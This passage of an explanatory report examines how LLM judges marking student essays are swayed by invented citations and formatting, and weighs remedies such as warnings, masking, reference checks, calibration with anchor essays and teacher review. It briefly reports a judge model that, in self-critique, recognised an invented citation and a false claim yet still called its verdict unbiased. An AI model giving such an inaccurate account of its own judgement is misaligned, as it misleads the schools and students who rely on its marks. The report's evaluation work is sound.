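Tutoring, unlike a single essay, also lets a researcher test whether a reference in one message raises the rating of a later message that doesn't contain it. The researcher could add a reference to the invented handbook to the tutor's first reply, leave the second reply unchanged, and ask the judge to rate only the second.

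## What reduces the pull of citations and polish?

Judging a pair in both orders cancels an order effect but doesn't reduce the influence of Callum's invented Harvard study. To do that, a school has to change the judge's instructions, the text the judge receives or the marks it returns.

### Warning the judge

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Telling models to ignore style did not work in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment, but a warning about citations can help. Yin and colleagues repeated their tests of citations and formatting with a prompt that described the bias being tested. In a separate test, each judge criticised its first verdict for that bias and then decided again. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer.

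| Judge and cue on the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

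The warning helped a lot with citations but not with formatting, while self-critique helped a little with both. Of the 106 pairs that Claude first got wrong, whether because of citations or for another reason, the warning corrected 62 and self-critique 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still called the verdict unbiased.

The test behind these gains always put the citations in the wrong answer, so a judge that distrusted every citation would have scored 100%. We therefore can't tell whether a warned judge would still credit Ines for citing a genuine study. In the software tasks of *Grounded but Not Immune*, similar safeguards against an expert's note also made judges discard helpful corrections. A school should try the warning on genuine references as well as invented ones.

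Asking a judge to reason step by step partly reduces its preference for formatting. In Soumik's test, this cut the formatted version's lead from 76 to 60 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4. A fuller method combined this reasoning with a rubric and judged each pair in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people on chatbot answers from 58.0% to 69.5% but did not reduce its bias towards formatting. The formatted version's lead was 73 points, slightly more than with the plain prompt.

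Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* that a clear rubric matters more than reasoning. When they removed the scoring criteria, the correlation between GPT-4o's scores and human scores for chatbot answers fell from 0.67 to 0.59. When the prompt included the criteria and a reference answer, reasoning made almost no difference.

But a longer rubric doesn't always improve essay marking. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) had five open models mark nearly 40,000 essays with either the full rubric or just the names of the criteria. For Llama 3.1 70B, the full rubric raised quadratically weighted kappa from 0.53 to 0.60 on essays that needed one overall mark, but lowered it from 0.32 to 0.24 on essays that needed six separate marks.

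### Putting every essay in the same plain format

Software can remove bold, emoji and list markers from every essay and send the judge only plain paragraphs. Soumik recommends putting texts in one format before comparing them, but did not test the effect. It almost certainly works for pure decoration, because two essays that differ only in their bold text become identical once it is removed.

Removing formatting is a problem when the rubric rewards something the software strips out, such as helpful headings in a long report or a table in a science report. The school could keep those features in a uniform style, or give the judge two versions of each report. With two versions, the judge would mark the reasoning from the plain one and the organisation from the original, so attractive formatting could affect only the organisation mark.

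Plain formatting doesn't change the wording, so the judge will still see any phrases that a chatbot has polished. A school could ask an LLM to rewrite every essay in the same style, but the LLM might repair a weak argument or drop a useful qualification, and the mark would then depend partly on the LLM's work.

### Hiding citations and checking them separately

Masking works similarly for citations. Software removes the references, the judge marks the argument without them, and a separate process checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A teacher or judge then uses the results to mark the evidence.

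If the software removes "as a Harvard study proved" from Callum's essay, he loses no marks he deserves. Ines, however, cites a real study. If the software removes her whole sentence, she loses a relevant finding, and her fair mark of 5 may fall back to 4. If it removes only the reference, the finding remains, but the judge can't distinguish it from an invented one. Where the rubric rewards evidence, masking without the later check would be unfair to her.

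*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) describes how to check the references in computing dissertations. The method first tests whether the web address or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) is valid, then compares the title with the authors and looks for matching details in indexes such as Google Scholar. A person reviews any reference that fails, because indexes have gaps and an odd layout can make a real reference look false. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) also warn that existing tools handle the messy formatting of real reference lists poorly. Callum's Harvard study has no title or author to look up, so the rubric should specify whether such a vague mention counts as a source.

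A program can help decide which references to check first. Given one invented and one real reference, the classifier in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 83% of the time, even when it came from a model that was not in the classifier's training data. That is accurate enough to help sort a long list, but not nearly accurate enough to justify accusing a student.

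The model judging the essay may be poor at checking references. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search classified 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and their average accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by calling nearly everything invalid, including 88% of the valid references. At those rates, if a class submitted 100 references and 5 were invented, it would flag all 5 and about 84 of the 95 genuine ones. Newer models may do better, but looking up each reference in a database is more direct.

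None of these checks would flag the book about sleep in old age that Callum cites, because the book exists. Someone has to compare it with his claim about teenagers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* describes current automated tools as unreliable for this step and recommends spot checks. A teacher could start with the sources that affect the mark. This research covers checking references and does not measure how masking them changes essay marks.

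### Subtracting the effect of style

A school can leave the essay unchanged and instead estimate how much a feature such as length adds to the judge's marks, then subtract that amount. This can easily remove too much, because pupils who write more also tend to earn better marks from people. On American pupils' essays, Kucia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between length and human marks, compared with 0.47 between length and marks from Llama 3.1 70B.

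Suppose the model's marks have a correlation of 0.65 with the human marks. If the school removes everything that length predicts from the model's marks, the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.71 \times 0.47}{\sqrt{1 - 0.47^2}} \approx 0.36$$

The adjusted marks would have no link with length but would agree much less with the human markers. On essays by English learners, however, length had a correlation of 0.18 with human marks and 0.33 with the model's, so the model's marks may have had some excess correlation with length to remove.

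A better adjustment subtracts only the extra credit that the judge gives compared with trained teachers:

$$\text{adjusted mark} = \text{judge's mark} - (\beta_{\text{judge}} - \beta_{\text{teacher}})\,x$$

Here x is the feature, and each β is the effect of that feature on the mark. If a fitting reference raises the judge's mark by 0.9 and teachers' marks by 0.3, the school subtracts 0.6 from the judge's mark.

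The feature x has to distinguish good references from bad ones. Suppose the judge also adds 0.9 for an invented reference, while teachers who know it is invented add nothing. If x records only that an essay has a reference, Ines and Callum both lose 0.6, and Callum, whose reference is invented, keeps 0.3 he doesn't deserve. If x records the result of checking the reference, the school can subtract 0.6 from Ines's mark and the full 0.9 from Callum's.

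### Using several judges

A panel of different models can reduce errors that only one model makes. Its value depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.39, so nine judges provided only as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five runs from a small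 Qwen judge, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

A panel's bias toward citations and formatting is the average of its members' biases. The five judges in Soumik's test gave formatted answers an average lead of 53 points. GPT-4o alone gave them a lead of 10, so a school worried about formatting would have done better with that one judge than with all five. A panel is more useful when its members have opposite biases.

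Some methods pull each judge's verdicts towards the panel's consensus. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to do this without human marks, and the average correlation with human rankings of chatbots rose from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that the method could reinforce a bias most judges share.

### Calibrating a judge with anchor essays

Sunkavalli's audit tests corrections on student writing and measures how much judges differ before correction. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, fixing the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The audit covered 2,377 essays, of which 977 were the Brazilian practice essays described earlier and 1,400 were in English. One of the twelve judges became unavailable during the study, so only eleven marked the English essays.

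On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge's average mark was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's, yet all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human marks, from 0.47 to 0.56. On the English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human markers differed by about 1%. Even after allowing for the wider range expected from eleven judges than from two people, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human markers'.

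Some of the registered predictions failed. Correcting for severity did not change the ranking of the judges by more than chance could explain. Sunkavalli had also expected model updates to change severity but not agreement with human markers, yet agreement changed in four of five cases. The planned comparison of halo effects suggested that the judges might have a stronger halo than trained people, but a later check on matching essays and criteria suggested the opposite, so that question remains open.

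Sunkavalli added the tests of remedies after registration, so they are exploratory. In one test, six cheaper judges scored each of five criteria in a separate call. The median halo, the correlation left between criteria after accounting for an essay's overall quality, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls might stop Callum's citation from raising his mark for answering the objection, but it could still raise his mark for supported reasons.

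Another test used anchor essays, which people had already marked, to estimate each judge's severity, then shifted all of that judge's marks to compensate. The judges' typical error was 191 points without the correction, 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Stretching the scale as well as shifting it reduced the error to 154, but a more flexible correction only reduced it to 178.

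Using 30 to 100 anchor essays removed most of the error that this method could remove. The remaining error was still large and came from disagreements about individual essays. With Amazon's Nova Lite and a pass mark of 600, wrong pass-or-fail decisions fell from 57% to 26% of all essays (10% wrongly failed and 16% wrongly passed). Some of these decisions may have been counted as wrong because of errors in the human marks, which the study had to treat as correct.

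Repeating the judgement did not solve this problem. Nine of the twelve judges needed only one run to give reasonably repeatable marks, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's marks were further from one trained marker's than a second trained marker's were. Repetition can bring a small gain. Yamauchi and colleagues found that averaging five runs raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores from 0.635 to 0.666.

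A judge may also need a different offset for each criterion. When Kucia and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B only the names of the criteria, it marked English learners' grammar 1.04 points too low on a five-point scale but their cohesion only 0.12 too low. A single offset for both would leave grammar marks too low and make cohesion marks too high. The marks may have been low partly because the prompt did not say that the writers were learners.

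Kucia and colleagues also calculated how many human-marked essays it takes to detect an offset. For the learners' essays, five were usually enough. When the offset was only 0.05 points on a six-point scale, they needed 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in another. Their method tried 5 essays, then 10, then 15, and so on, and stopped at the first clear result, so it underestimates how many are needed.

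Detecting an offset is also much easier than measuring it. If the differences between judge and human marks have a standard deviation of 0.6, five essays give a 95% interval of about ±0.75. If the estimated offset is 1.04, the true offset could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.8. With 100 essays, the interval narrows to ±0.12.

### A correct class average with an unfair ranking

Suppose a judge marks every essay in a class of ten one mark too low, but adds two marks for an invented study. Only Callum has one. The judge's average is 0.8 too low, so the school adds 0.8 to every mark:

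| | Teacher | Judge | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Callum, with the invented study | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Average of the other eight | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Class average | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Callum gets 1.8 marks too many and the other nine students each get 0.2 too few, so the class average is now exactly right. But Callum is still one mark ahead of Ines when he should be one mark behind.

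If the school had estimated the offset from anchor essays without invented sources, it would have added 1.0. Everyone's mark would then be right except Callum's, which would be a 5. Even a more elaborate conversion would keep Callum ahead of Ines if it used only the judge's marks and preserved their order, so the school needs information about the citation itself.

### Why corrections expire

An offset belongs to one version of a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

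| Change of model | Change in average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction of the change varied even within one model family, so a school can't predict the next change from the last one. A school that kept its old offset when it switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen a false drop of 133 points in its students' writing scores. Calibrating the new version on 100 anchor essays removed this drop on average, although a single calibration was typically off by about 7 points.

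The school can detect such a change by having the old and new versions mark the same 20 essays and comparing the two marks for each. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this caught four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift took about 100 essays. The comparison needs no new human marks, but the school must run it before losing access to the old version or keep that version's marks on file.

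A new rubric can also make an offset obsolete. When Sunkavalli replaced five separate marks with one overall mark for the same essays, some judges' severity shifted by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks.

Students can also change how they write. If the judge adds two marks for an invented study and one student in ten cites one, the class average is 0.2 marks too high. If half the class starts doing so, it is 1.0 too high, even though the model and rubric are the same. Re-marking old essays can't reveal this change, so the school also has to check the references in new ones.

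### Which essays should a teacher read?

Even after calibration, Sunkavalli considers none of the twelve judges fit to make pass-or-fail decisions alone. Teachers could read the essays marked near the pass mark, but there may be many of them. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 160 points, the chance of a wrong decision falls below 5% only when a mark is more than about 263 points from the pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, a teacher would have to read every essay marked between 337 and 863. The real range may be narrower, because part of the 160 points is error in the human marks.

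A teacher who reads only borderline essays could also miss Callum's if his invented study raises his mark well above the boundary. The school should therefore send a teacher any essay whose references fail the check. It could also have the judge mark each essay with and without its references and formatting, and send those whose grade changes. Such a change doesn't prove bias, since a genuine study may deserve credit, but it helps the teacher see what to check. Disagreement between judges is another reason for review.

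A random sample is still necessary, because a bias that all the judges share may not trigger any of these checks. If 2% of essays have badly inflated marks, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. The teacher should mark the sampled essays before seeing the judge's mark or explanation, since either could influence the teacher's mark. But the teacher does need the results of the reference check, or they may give credit for the same invented study that the judge did.
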